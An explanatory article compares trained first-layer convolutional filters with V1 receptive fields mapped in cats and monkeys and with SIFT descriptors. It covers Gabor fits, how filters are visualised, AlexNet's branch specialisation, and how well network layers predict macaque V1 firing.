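# First-layer convolutional filters compared with SIFT descriptors and V1 receptive fields

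## What are convolutional filters, V1 receptive fields and SIFT descriptors?

A convolutional network is a computer program that recognises images by passing them through a series of layers, each processing the previous layer's output. Training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside these layers. In the first layer, the numbers form small arrays called filters. A trained filter displayed as a picture usually looks like an oriented edge, a few stripes, a blob or a contrast between two colours. Neuroscientists had drawn similar patterns decades earlier when they mapped cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Engineers had also built patterns like these into SIFT, a hand-designed method for matching points between photographs.

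Convolutional filters, V1 receptive fields and SIFT descriptors differ in kind more than they appear to in pictures. A filter is an array of weights, a receptive field is a summary of how a neuron behaves, and a SIFT descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that describes one image patch.

### Convolution, channels, pooling and depth

A network applies a filter by sliding it over the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. This sliding weighted sum is convolution. For an image x and a filter w, the output at position (i, j) is

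y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

usually with a constant, the bias, added at the end. (Mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it. Networks skip the flip, which makes no difference when training chooses the weights anyway.)

Take this 3 by 3 filter:

```
−1   0   +1
−1   0   +1
−1   0   +1
```

On a flat patch where every pixel has brightness 5, the left column contributes −15 and the right column +15, so the output is 0. On a step edge with brightness 2 in the left and middle columns and 8 in the right column, the output is −6 + 24 = 18. If the edge is reversed, so that the columns read 8, 2, 2, the output is −24 + 6 = −18. A horizontal edge, dark above and bright below, gives 0 because the left and right columns hold the same values. Brightening the whole patch by a fixed amount changes none of these results because the weights sum to zero.

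An image is a stack of two-dimensional maps called channels. A colour photograph has three channels, one each for red, green and blue. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer has 27 weights, nine for each channel, and the network adds the 27 products into one number. If the weights are the same in all three channels, the filter measures brightness and looks grey when displayed. If they have opposite signs in red and green, it measures a colour contrast. The filter uses the same 27 weights at every position, whatever the size of the image. Its outputs at all positions form one new channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, point out that reusing one filter at every location keeps the number of weights small.

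The network then applies a rectifier, the function max(0, x), to the weighted sum. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The step edge still gives 18, but the reversed edge now gives 0, the same as a blank wall. To detect both edges, a network needs a second filter with the signs swapped.

Pooling then combines the filter's outputs at neighbouring positions into one number, usually their maximum or average. If each row of an image is 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8, the filter gives 0, 0, 18, 18, 0, 0 as it slides across. The maximum is 18, and it stays 18 if the edge moves one pixel to the left. Pooling therefore preserves the presence of an edge of this orientation but loses its exact position.

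Later layers repeat these operations on channels instead of pixels. A unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, grows in later layers. A 3 by 3 filter applied to the outputs of another 3 by 3 filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling widens the region faster. Hadji and Wildes repeat the common account that layers progress from edges to parts of objects to whole objects, but present it as a view people advocate rather than a measured result.

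### Oriented cells in the visual cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the middle of the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, before they reach V1. In the early 1950s the physiologist Stephen Kuffler showed that output cells of the cat's retina have centre-surround receptive fields. An "on-centre" cell fires faster when light falls on a small round centre and slower when light falls on the surrounding ring. An "off-centre" cell does the opposite. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, working in Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, set out to map cells in the cortex with the small spots of light that Kuffler had used.

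In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that for about a month cortical cells did not respond to spots and rings. Then, several hours into recording one unusually stable cell, he and Wiesel were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector when the cell began to fire "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel worried for months that the response was an optical artefact. Hubel thought that recording several cells in succession along the same electrode track should have settled the matter, because the cells responded best to different orientations, which a flaw in the optics would hardly produce.

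Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on 45 cells from 24 cats. They shone a small spot on one place after another and marked where it raised or lowered the cell's firing. The excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, not in rings. In one cell, a vertical slit of light 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long produced a strong response. A horizontal slit of the same size produced no response, and neither did a large disc covering the whole field. Hubel and Wiesel explained that the effects of light on different parts of the field add together or cancel. The vertical slit covered only the long excitatory strip, while the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory flanks. The edge filter above does the same arithmetic, with positive weights for the excitatory regions and negative weights for the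 inhibitory ones.

Not every cell worked that way. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. A simple cell had to meet four conditions:

- its field divides into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions;
- light adds up within each region;
- the two kinds of region oppose each other;
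- the map predicts the response to other shapes, still or moving.

Turning the best slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The count of 233 may be too high, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of those cells mainly with moving stimuli and conceded that some might have turned out complex on closer study. Among the 116 whose regions they mapped with more certainty, only 17 had just two regions side by side, like the edge filter. The rest had a central strip or area with a flank on each side, which suits a bar or a pair of bars better than an edge.

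Complex cells also require a particular orientation, but they tolerate changes of position. One had a field of 5 by 16 degrees and responded to a vertical edge almost anywhere along the 16 degrees. A map made with small spots could not predict this response. A complex cell therefore has no single image of weights to show beside a filter.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for simple and complex cells. In their scheme, several on-centre geniculate cells whose centres lie along a straight line excite one simple cell, which gives it a long excitatory strip. Several simple cells whose receptive fields share an orientation but have slightly different positions then excite one complex cell, so it responds to an edge at any of those positions. They called these proposals tentative, and in 1981 Hubel still said that nobody knew the exact connections behind orientation selectivity.

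Artificial neural networks nonetheless adopted the scheme. Fukushima's Neocognitron, which Hadji and Wildes regard as probably the earliest convolutional network, alternates "simple" units, which perform roughly a convolution and a rectification, with "complex" units, which perform something like average pooling. LeNet, a 1998 handwriting-recognition network and the model for most later designs, added training by backpropagation, which adjusts every weight to reduce the network's errors. Pooling therefore resembles complex cells by design, but the weights of the trained filters are learned, which is why pictures of those filters are interesting.

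Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, found the same types of cell in monkeys as in cats, but with smaller fields and in quite different proportions. Of 272 cells in macaques, they could firmly classify 25 as simple and 177 as complex. Another 53 were "hypercomplex", meaning that the response fell when the line grew too long. They thought 25 was an undercount because most simple cells are small and hard to isolate, and some electrode tracks had stopped short of the layers that contain them. Even so, they expected only three or four simple cells in about thirty in a good track through the full thickness of the cortex. Clear colour-specific responses were rarer than they had expected, appearing in 6 of the 25 simple cells and 12 of the 177 complex cells. Claims that first-layer filters "look like V1" usually compare them with simple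 cells, which were a minority of the cells in these recordings from monkey V1.

### The Gabor function

Hubel and Wiesel drew their maps by hand. Later physiologists showed animals random patterns of light and dark, known as white noise, and estimated from the firing how much each pixel contributed. This yields an array of weights for each cell, and comparing many such arrays calls for a formula with a few adjustable numbers. The standard choice is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) envelope. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, write it with five parameters:

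w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

u = i cos θ + j sin θ,  v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

Here i and j are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the field. The second line rotates them, so that u runs across the stripes and v runs along them.

| Parameter | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Orientation θ | Rotates the whole pattern. At θ = 0 the stripes are vertical. |
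| Wavelength λ | Sets the width of the stripes. The spatial frequency is 1/λ, so a short wavelength means fine stripes. |
| Phase φ | Slides the stripes under the envelope. At 0° a bright bar sits in the centre between dark flanks, at 180° a dark bar does, and at 90° the centre falls on the border between bright and dark, which gives an edge. |
| Envelope width σ | Sets how far the pattern extends. A σ that is small relative to λ leaves room for one bar or edge, and a large one shows many stripes. |
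| Aspect ratio γ | Stretches or shortens the envelope along the stripes. At γ = 0.5 it is twice as long as it is wide, and at γ = 1 it is round. |

Most of the arrangements in the 1962 paper correspond to different phases of this formula. The symmetrical fields are near 0° or 180°, the two-region fields are near 90°, and the fields with unequal flanks lie between. However, when the phase is 0° and the envelope is narrow, the positive weights outweigh the negative ones, so the model would respond to a uniformly lit patch, whereas real simple cells hardly respond to uniform light. Mély and Serre also note that derivatives of a Gaussian fit simple cells very well. A good Gabor fit therefore shows that a pattern is local, oriented and striped, but not that the brain or a network computes Gabor functions in particular.

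A filter's weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies the pixels, whereas the weights fitted to a cell summarise everything that happens between the retina and that cell, including the geniculate relay, and need not correspond to the strength of any synapse. The full model of a simple cell also needs a nonlinear step after the weighted sum, because the firing rate cannot go below zero and levels off when the input is strong. If that step is max(0, x), the model is the same as a first-layer unit. Many models of V1 also divide each cell's output by the activity of its neighbours.

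The usual model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two Gabor functions that differ only in phase, by 90°, and adds the results. As a grating drifts across the field, one squared output falls while the other rises, so the sum stays about constant; Wiskott (2021), in *Visual Receptive Fields*, compares this to the rule sin² + cos² = 1. The sum is also the same for an edge and its mirror image. Pooling over one rectified channel tolerates shifts too, but it still distinguishes the two edges, because rectification has already set the response to the mirror image to zero. Among the monkey complex cells that responded best to edges, Hubel and Wiesel found some that responded to both an edge and its mirror image and others that responded to only one.

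### What SIFT was made for

The computer scientist David Lowe introduced SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) in 1999 to find the same physical point in different photographs, such as the corner of a window in two pictures of a building taken from different distances and in different light. A program that can match many such points can stitch photographs into a panorama, work out where the camera stood, or recognise a known object in a cluttered scene. SIFT summarises the directions in which brightness changes around each chosen point as a list of 128 numbers, and two points probably match if their lists are close. It computes these numbers without any training. SIFT belongs to the period before deep learning, when, as Hadji and Wildes describe it, engineers designed the transformation of the image by hand and only the final classifier learned from data.

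### Three kinds of resemblance

"First-layer filters resemble V1" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Calling these similar can mean that their weights look alike when drawn as pictures. Researchers test this by fitting Gabor functions to the filters and to the V1 cells' receptive-field maps, then comparing the fitted orientations, wavelengths, phases and proportions. The test requires a map of weights, so it can include simple cells but not complex ones. It can include SIFT's gradient measurements, which can be rewritten as small filters with weights much like −1, 0, +1, but not the SIFT descriptor itself, which is not a map of weights.

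It can also mean that they respond alike to images. To check this, a researcher shows the same images to an animal and a network and tests whether the network's outputs predict how the animal's cells fire. Filters and cells with matching weights can still respond differently, because rectification, pooling and division by neighbouring activity all come after the weighted sum. A pooled channel and a complex cell can also respond alike even though the cell has no weight picture to compare.

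Finally, it can mean that the patterns exist for the same reason. An engineer chose SIFT's gradients, an optimisation procedure set the network's weights, and evolution and early development shaped the cat's cortex. The structure of natural images may explain why all three ended up with oriented edges, but the likeness is weak evidence for a shared cause because quite different processes can produce the same striped patch. Wiskott argues more modestly that if a model that optimises some objective ends up with filters like those of real cells, this supports the idea that the objective explains the cells. A stronger test is to change the supposed cause, for instance by training on different images or for a different task, and see whether the filters change too.

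## What do trained first-layer filters look like, and why can people read them?

To compare a filter with a receptive-field map, a researcher first has to turn the filter's weights into a picture. This is easy in the first layer, because each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel. An 11 by 11 filter therefore has the same layout as an 11 by 11 colour image, with three numbers at every position. The weights only need to be rescaled, since they can be negative and a screen accepts values from 0 to 255.

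### From weights to a picture

The usual method stretches the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 255:

p = 255 · (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

Tamura (2025) displays filters this way in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*. For the 3 by 3 edge filter with columns −1, 0, +1, the formula gives a black column, a mid-grey column and a white column. A position in a colour filter with weights +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue appears as (255, 0, 128), a deep pink. With the signs swapped, it appears as (0, 255, 128), a bluish green. A pink patch beside a green one therefore marks a contrast between red and green.

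The scaling can mislead in two ways. Zero becomes mid-grey only if the largest and smallest weights are equal and opposite. In a filter whose weights run from −1 to +3, zero becomes 64, a dark grey, so pixels that have no effect on the output look as if they reduce it. If the program scales each filter separately, a filter with tiny weights also looks as vivid as one with weights a hundred times larger. Using one scale for the whole layer avoids this, but filters with small weights then look plain grey.

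A dark pixel in a picture of a filter marks a place where darkness raises the output, which makes sense only if inputs can be negative. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) subtracted the average training image from every input to AlexNet, the network whose large win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest drew wide attention to deep learning. A negative input value therefore means that the pixel is darker than average for its position.

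### The patch that excites a filter most

A picture of a first-layer filter also shows, apart from overall contrast, the image patch that excites the filter most. If the patch is a list of numbers x and the filter is a list of weights w, the output is w·x plus the bias. Doubling a patch's contrast doubles w·x, so patches can be compared fairly only if they have the same strength, measured by the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

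Suppose that every patch has norm c, and let t = c/‖w‖. Then tw is the filter's own pattern, scaled to the same norm as the patches. A squared distance cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖x − tw‖² = ‖x‖² − 2t(w·x) + t²‖w‖² = 2c² − 2t(w·x)

and therefore

w·x ≤ c²/t = c‖w‖

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if the distance is zero, which means x = tw, so the patch that gives the largest output has exactly the filter's shape. Adding the bias does not change which patch this is, and neither does the rectifier as long as the largest output is positive.

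The edge filter has norm √6, about 2.45. For patches with that norm, the filter's own pattern gives an output of 6. A sharp step, with one dark column and two bright ones, gives 4.9. A single bright pixel in the right-hand column gives 2.45, and a uniform patch gives 0.

A picture of a first-layer unit's weights leaves out very little about the unit, because its output depends on the patch only through the dot product w·x. For a filter with 363 weights, the patch can change in 362 independent directions without altering the output. Zeiler and Fergus observed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that researchers had mostly limited such pictures to the first layer, since the weights of later layers multiply channels instead of pixels.

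This result depends on holding the norm fixed. If each pixel instead has a maximum and minimum brightness, the best patch sets pixels to the maximum where the weight is positive and to the minimum where it is negative. A Gabor-like filter would then respond most to hard black and white stripes that do not fade at the edges. The stripes would have the same orientation and spacing under either constraint, so these are the safest properties to read from the filter.

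The patterns people see in first-layer filters are far from concepts. "A blue blob" or "fine diagonal stripes" describes a filter much better than the name of any object. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, compared the image regions where each first-layer unit of a close copy of AlexNet responds with regions labelled by colour, texture or object. Only 13 of the 96 units reached an overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 4 per cent with any label. The best overlaps were 11 per cent, for the colour red and for a "veined" texture. One unit's best match was "sky", at 6 per cent.

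### AlexNet's 96 filters

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 weights. The layer has 34,848 weights in total, about 0.06 per cent of the network's 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues initialised these weights with white Gaussian noise, meaning independent random numbers, and trained the network only on labelled photographs. Before training, every filter would have looked like coloured static, so any order in the filters afterwards came from training.

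Most of the trained filters fall into two groups. The first group has black-and-white stripes that fade towards the edges, much like Gabor functions, in many orientations and widths. The second has soft coloured blobs, or broad areas of one colour next to another, that vary slowly across the filter's 11-pixel width.

InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers described in 2014, was also trained on ImageNet but has a quite different design. Most of its first-layer filters are again Gabor-like stripes or colour contrasts, although they look messier than those of other networks. A plausible cause is that the training signal reached the first layer only weakly, because InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

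The Gabor-like filters in InceptionV1 and other networks almost always come in pairs, with one filter close to the negative of the other. These pairs are useful because the rectifier removes negative outputs, so a single filter can respond to an edge but not to the same edge with light and dark swapped.

Tamura measured one such pair in a variant of AlexNet. Both filters had nearly vertical stripes, with best orientations 0.45 degrees apart, but their phases differed by 154 degrees, close to the 180 that would make them exact opposites. Their responses to 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.62. A casual reader could therefore label both filters "vertical stripes" even though they tend to respond to opposite things.

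### Why colour ended up on one graphics card

AlexNet was too large to train efficiently on one graphics card of the time, so Krizhevsky and colleagues divided it between two. Each card held half of the first-layer filters, and the two halves of the network exchanged information only after the second layer. When they displayed the first layer, they found the black-and-white Gabor filters on one card and the slowly varying colour filters on the other, although they had not assigned either type to a card.

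Voss, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that this split recurs whenever AlexNet is retrained. They also found it in other architectures with the first few layers divided in two, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains this. If one card happens to start with slightly more colour information in its first layer, its second-layer filters can build on colour more easily than on stripes, so training shapes them to use colour. Training then strengthens that card's first-layer colour filters because its second layer depends on them. Voss and colleagues call this explanation an intuition, and they did not track the loop during training.

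They did test a related idea, that the division exists even in networks with no barrier. They used the weights between the first two convolutional layers of an InceptionV1. These layers are not split. They ignored the signs of the weights and arranged them in a table, with first-layer filters along one side and second-layer filters along the other. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table, to see which filters connect to similar partners. The largest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. Colour filters and stripe filters evidently feed largely different second-layer filters even without a barrier, and the barrier in AlexNet sorted them onto separate cards.

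The next largest pattern seemed to follow spatial frequency, so Voss and colleagues predicted that a layer with more branches would also sort its filters by stripe width. They trained a small network with four branches. One held fine black-and-white patterns, another medium patterns that were mostly black and white, a third medium colour patterns, and the fourth broad colour patterns. This fit the prediction, but they showed only one such network and judged the sorting by eye.

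Tamura gave each first-layer filter in an AlexNet variant an orientation index and a colour index, both between 0 and 1. The colour index depends on how closely the red, green and blue weights agree, so a grey filter scores near 0. The network's first layer has 32 separate streams of two filters each, and the streams merge in pairs from one convolutional layer to the next until two remain. Streams 0 to 15 therefore stay separate from streams 16 to 31 until after the fifth convolutional layer. In the example Tamura shows, many filters in streams 0 to 15 were selective for orientation and those in streams 16 to 31 for colour. The two filters in stream 2 had colour indices of about 0.003, while the two in stream 21 had 0.990 and 0.992.

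Tamura trained 16 copies of the network from different random starting weights. In every copy, how much two filters differed in orientation and colour selectivity depended on how soon their outputs merged. Deleting a stream's filters reduced accuracy more when they had similar degrees of selectivity than when they did not. This suggests that sorting filters by selectivity helps the network and is more than a side effect of training. However, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for only 44 to 46 per cent of images, compared with about 82 per cent for AlexNet, so the deletion result may not hold for a more accurate network.

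Similar sorting occurs deeper in networks. In one InceptionV1 layer, Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related units in a single branch, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 units. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. That branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which could be enough to attract curves, but they point out that the matching branch one layer earlier has the same filter size and specialises in colour. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples from later layers of the same network, where similar features tend to be in branches with the same filter size. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) examines the role of gradient descent, and reports that branched networks which generate animal images separate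 fur, whiskers and spots without being explicitly trained to do so.

### Filters too small to show a pattern

Many later networks start with 3 by 3 filters. The display procedure and the best-patch argument still apply, but these filters show little. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold repeat every two pixels, so a 3-pixel window fits one and a half cycles of those and only part of a cycle of much broader stripes. A 3 by 3 filter can suggest a light side and a dark side, or a bright line down the middle, but it cannot show several stripes fading under an envelope.

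Fitting a Gabor function to a grey 3 by 3 filter also reveals little about the filter's shape. The function has five shape parameters, and a fit must also choose its height and the two coordinates of its centre. With eight adjustable numbers for only nine weights, a close fit is almost guaranteed. An 11 by 11 grey filter has 121 weights, so a close fit with the same eight numbers is real evidence about its shape.

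Small filters are harder for people to read but do not make a network worse, so an easily read first layer is no sign of a better network. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A network that began with 5 by 5 filters misclassified 10.3 per cent of the test images, and one that began with 3 by 3 filters misclassified 9.1 per cent. The second network was also deeper, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

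Large filters do not guarantee Gabor patterns either. Springenberg and colleagues also trained a 12-layer network on ImageNet whose first layer, like AlexNet's, had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, applied at every fourth pixel. The next layer used 1 by 1 filters, which mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. This network did almost as well as AlexNet, with 41.2 per cent of its first guesses wrong compared with 40.7 per cent. Yet the usual Gabor filters appeared only in its third layer, not its first. Springenberg and colleagues did not explain why. The 1 by 1 layer may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause, because InceptionV1 also has a 1 by 1 layer in second place and still has Gabor-like filters in its first. Although the result comes from a single network, it shows that good recognition does not require Gabor filters in the first layer.

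### Dead filters and a stride that was too long

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of filters to look for faults. While training their own network, they saw that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest. To correct this, whenever a filter's root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1, they scaled the filter down to bring that value back to 0.1.

They then displayed the first two layers of AlexNet. Some first-layer filters were "dead", with no useful pattern. The others had either very fine or very broad patterns, with little in between. They also saw artefacts in the second layer, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moves 4 pixels between one output and the next.

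A long stride causes trouble because sparse sampling can turn fine stripes into broad ones, an effect called aliasing. Take a filter whose output rises and falls every 5 pixels as it crosses a striped shirt. At the positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, the output is

1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1.00

These six numbers trace one smooth wave 20 pixels long. The next layer receives the same values from this filter as it would if the output really changed that slowly. Samples taken every 4 pixels can correctly represent only waves of 8 pixels or longer. With a stride of 2, the limit falls to 4 pixels, so the samples preserve the true width of the 5-pixel stripes.

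A picture of a filter does not show the stride at which the network applies it. AlexNet's finely striped filters look sound as pictures, but a stride of 4 misrepresents stripes that narrow. Zeiler and Fergus had to look at the second layer to see the resulting distortion.

They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinct patterns and fewer dead filters, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. Accuracy improved as well:

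| Network | First guess wrong | Correct label not in the first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Both rows are for single networks on the ImageNet validation images. The improvement cannot all be credited to the first layer, because the redesigned network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and removed the limits on connections in later layers that came from using two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus did not test each change separately. Still, the pictures led them to a specific fault and a sensible fix, which most visualisations of networks do not do.

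### Vision transformers

Like a convolutional network, a vision transformer begins with weighted sums of pixels. It cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the pixels of each square by learned weights. This is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the filter's width. A 16 by 16 filter has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 weights, one for each colour at each pixel, and the patch that gives the largest output is again the filter's own pattern.

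Single filters are nevertheless harder to interpret here, because no rectifier acts on each output before the next layer combines them. Suppose that one filter measures vertical stripes and another measures a red blob. A second network could replace them with their sum and their difference, suitably scaled, and undo the mixing in its later weights. It would compute the same function, but both filters would look like stripes laid over a blob. (The normalisation step in most vision transformers limits which mixtures work, though it still allows a great many.)

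In a convolutional network, the rectifier prevents this exchange of filters for mixtures of them. If two filters give 3 and −3, rectifying them separately and then adding gives 3, while adding first and then rectifying gives 0. The mixed filters would therefore pass different information to the next layer, so training can favor particular filters.

A trained transformer's filters can still look orderly, but its design does less to make them so. It is safer to plot the principal components of the whole set, which are the patterns along which the filters vary most, than to plot individual filters. Rotating the filters among themselves leaves these components unchanged, so they describe what the layer measures regardless of how training happened to distribute it among the filters.

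## How closely do first-layer filters match V1 cells?

First-layer filters resemble V1 simple cells more in shape than in behaviour. Gabor functions fit both fairly well, but the outputs of a network's first layer predict the firing of V1 cells poorly. In the main test on monkeys, the fifth layer predicted firing best.

### Gabor fits to V1 cells

The classic evidence for Gabor-shaped receptive fields comes from Jones and Palmer (1987), who studied simple cells in anaesthetised cats. They mapped each cell's receptive field by flashing small light and dark spots at random positions and averaging the spots that came just before each spike. They then fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to each map by least squares. For most cells, the residuals were hard to tell from noise.

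Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, repeated the exercise in cats with photographs instead of spots. They fitted a small model to each cell. One filter slides over the image, a modified rectifier keeps positive outputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number α, and a Gaussian map adds up the results around the cell's position. If α is 1, negative outputs are also unchanged and the model reduces to a single linear filter, as for a simple cell. If α is 0, the model adds up rectified outputs from neighbouring positions, so it tolerates small shifts like a complex cell. The fitted values of α varied widely, and a statistical test showed no significant sign of two separate groups. Simple cells may therefore be one end of a range more than a distinct type.

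The Gabor function left a median of 7.3 per cent of the variance unexplained in area 17, the cat's V1, and 9.1 per cent in the neighbouring area 18. It fitted complex-like cells as well as simple-like ones. These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the fit, because Nguyen and colleagues left out cells whose models predicted responses poorly and fitted the Gabor function to each filter after the Gaussian map had blurred it. Fits to the unblurred weights were substantially worse.

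Two cells can both fit a Gabor function closely and still look quite different, since one may have a single bar and the other several stripes. Ringach (2002) described the range of shapes in macaque V1 with two numbers:

n_x = σ_x · f,  n_y = σ_y · f

Here f is the spatial frequency, σ_x is the width of the envelope across the stripes and σ_y is its length along them. Most of the visible pattern lies within two standard deviations of the centre, so about 4n_x cycles show. A field with n_x = 0.5 shows two bright and two dark stripes, while one with n_x = 0.1 shows less than half a cycle and looks like a blob.

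Larger values of n_x and n_y also make a cell more selective. For a linear filter with a round envelope and n_x = n_y = 0.5, turning a grating about 18 degrees away from the best orientation cuts the response to 61 per cent of its peak. When both values are 0.25, the same drop requires a turn of about 37 degrees.

Ringach found that macaque simple cells lie roughly along a curve rather than filling the whole range of possible n_x and n_y combinations. The curve starts with blobs, where n_x and n_y are small and about equal. Further along, fields with more stripes also tend to be longer. In cats, Nguyen and colleagues also found blobs near the start of the curve, but many of their mid-range fields were shorter along the stripes than across them. The pattern came closer to Ringach's when they removed the complex-like cells.

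A set of network filters could therefore all be good Gabor functions and still match V1 poorly as a set, for instance if every filter had many stripes and none was a blob.

### Gabor fits to network filters

In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then fitted a Gabor function to each of its 64 first-layer filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. The average correlation between a filter and its fit was 89.14 per cent.

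Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a fit explains. The square of 0.8914 is 0.795, so the Gabor functions missed about 20 per cent of the variance in the filters, against 7 to 9 per cent in the cat cells. On these figures, Gabor functions fit the cells better than they fit the filters. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and because blurring made the cat fields smoother. Still, it does not support the idea that training produces Gabor filters more exactly than the brain does.

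The network also had an unusual extra layer, with a single 11 by 11 filter, which Bertoni and colleagues placed in front of the first layer to imitate the geniculate relay. Training turned this filter into a centre-surround pattern. The layer behind it then contained no blobs, only filters sharply tuned to orientation and a few with more complicated shapes. When they trained the same network without the extra layer, blobs and oriented filters appeared together. The 89 per cent therefore comes from a network whose extra layer helped separate blobs from oriented filters, and an ordinary first layer might score lower.

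The extra layer also makes the comparison with cells less direct, because the weights of the 64 filters multiply the outputs of the preceding filter rather than pixels. A V1 cell's receptive field map already includes the effect of the geniculate relay, so the fair counterpart would be the two network layers combined.

In a preprint of the study, Bertoni and colleagues reported a higher average, 92.61 per cent, but they analysed only the 48 filters that correlated best with their fits. They mention no such selection for the lower figure in the published paper. The training also differed, so the gap between the averages does not measure the effect of the selection alone.

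Bertoni and colleagues made the fits mainly to assign each filter a position and an orientation for a later analysis. They report that the orientations were quite evenly spread and that most filters had fine stripes, but they did not plot n_x against n_y alongside Ringach's cells. That plot would test the resemblance better than any average correlation.

### Predicting how V1 cells respond

A Gabor fit ignores everything that happens after the weighted sum. To include it, researchers treat one layer of a trained network as a fixed set of measurements and test how well those measurements predict recorded firing. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, used the formula

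r(x) = exp(w · Φ(x) + b)

where Φ(x) is the list of the layer's outputs for image x, and r(x) is the predicted firing rate of one cell. They fitted the weights w and the constant b separately for each cell, and left the network as ImageNet training had made it. The method therefore tests weighted mixtures of channels, not single filters. In their best model, about 20 of 256 channels carried most of the weight for a typical cell.

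The data came from two awake macaques and cover the 166 cells that responded most reliably. The monkeys saw 1,450 greyscale photographs and four sets of artificial textures made from them, each image for 60 milliseconds.

A V1 cell's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and a model that predicts responses from the image alone cannot predict that variation. Cadena and colleagues therefore scored models by the share of explainable variance they captured. Suppose a cell's spike counts have a variance of 10, of which 6 comes from differences between repeated showings of the same image. The other 4 is explainable, so a model that accounts for 2 of it scores 50 per cent.

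The network was VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers. Its first layer scored 31 per cent. The score rose to 51.6 per cent at the fifth layer and then fell steadily. Several other models have scores on the same recordings:

| Model | Explainable variance captured | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One linear filter per cell, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% | Cadena and colleagues |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% | Cadena and colleagues |
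| One convolutional layer fitted to the cells | 34.5% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Bank of Gabor filters, with simple and complex units | 45.6% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Three convolutional layers fitted to the cells | 49.8% | Cadena and colleagues |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% | Cadena and colleagues |

The top row is the most relevant to the claim that a V1 cell behaves like a first-layer unit. Its model has one weight per pixel, and each weight could take whatever value best fit the cell, so a filter that learned its weights from labelled photographs would be unlikely to do much better. One reason for the low score is that few of the recorded cells were clearly simple cells, and a single filter cannot tolerate shifts as complex cells do. The Gabor bank, which includes shift-tolerant units, scores nearly three times as high.

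The 31 per cent for VGG's first layer is harder to interpret because its filters are only 3 by 3 pixels. At the resolution Cadena and colleagues used, 3 pixels cover less than a tenth of a degree of the monkey's visual field. A unit in the fifth layer covers 24 pixels, or about 0.68 degrees, which is roughly the size of the cells' receptive fields. When the team enlarged or shrank the images, the best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields were the right size. The fifth layer at the original resolution still did best, though the fourth layer with smaller images was close behind. These checks began at the third layer, so they do not show how 11 by 11 filters like AlexNet's would have done.

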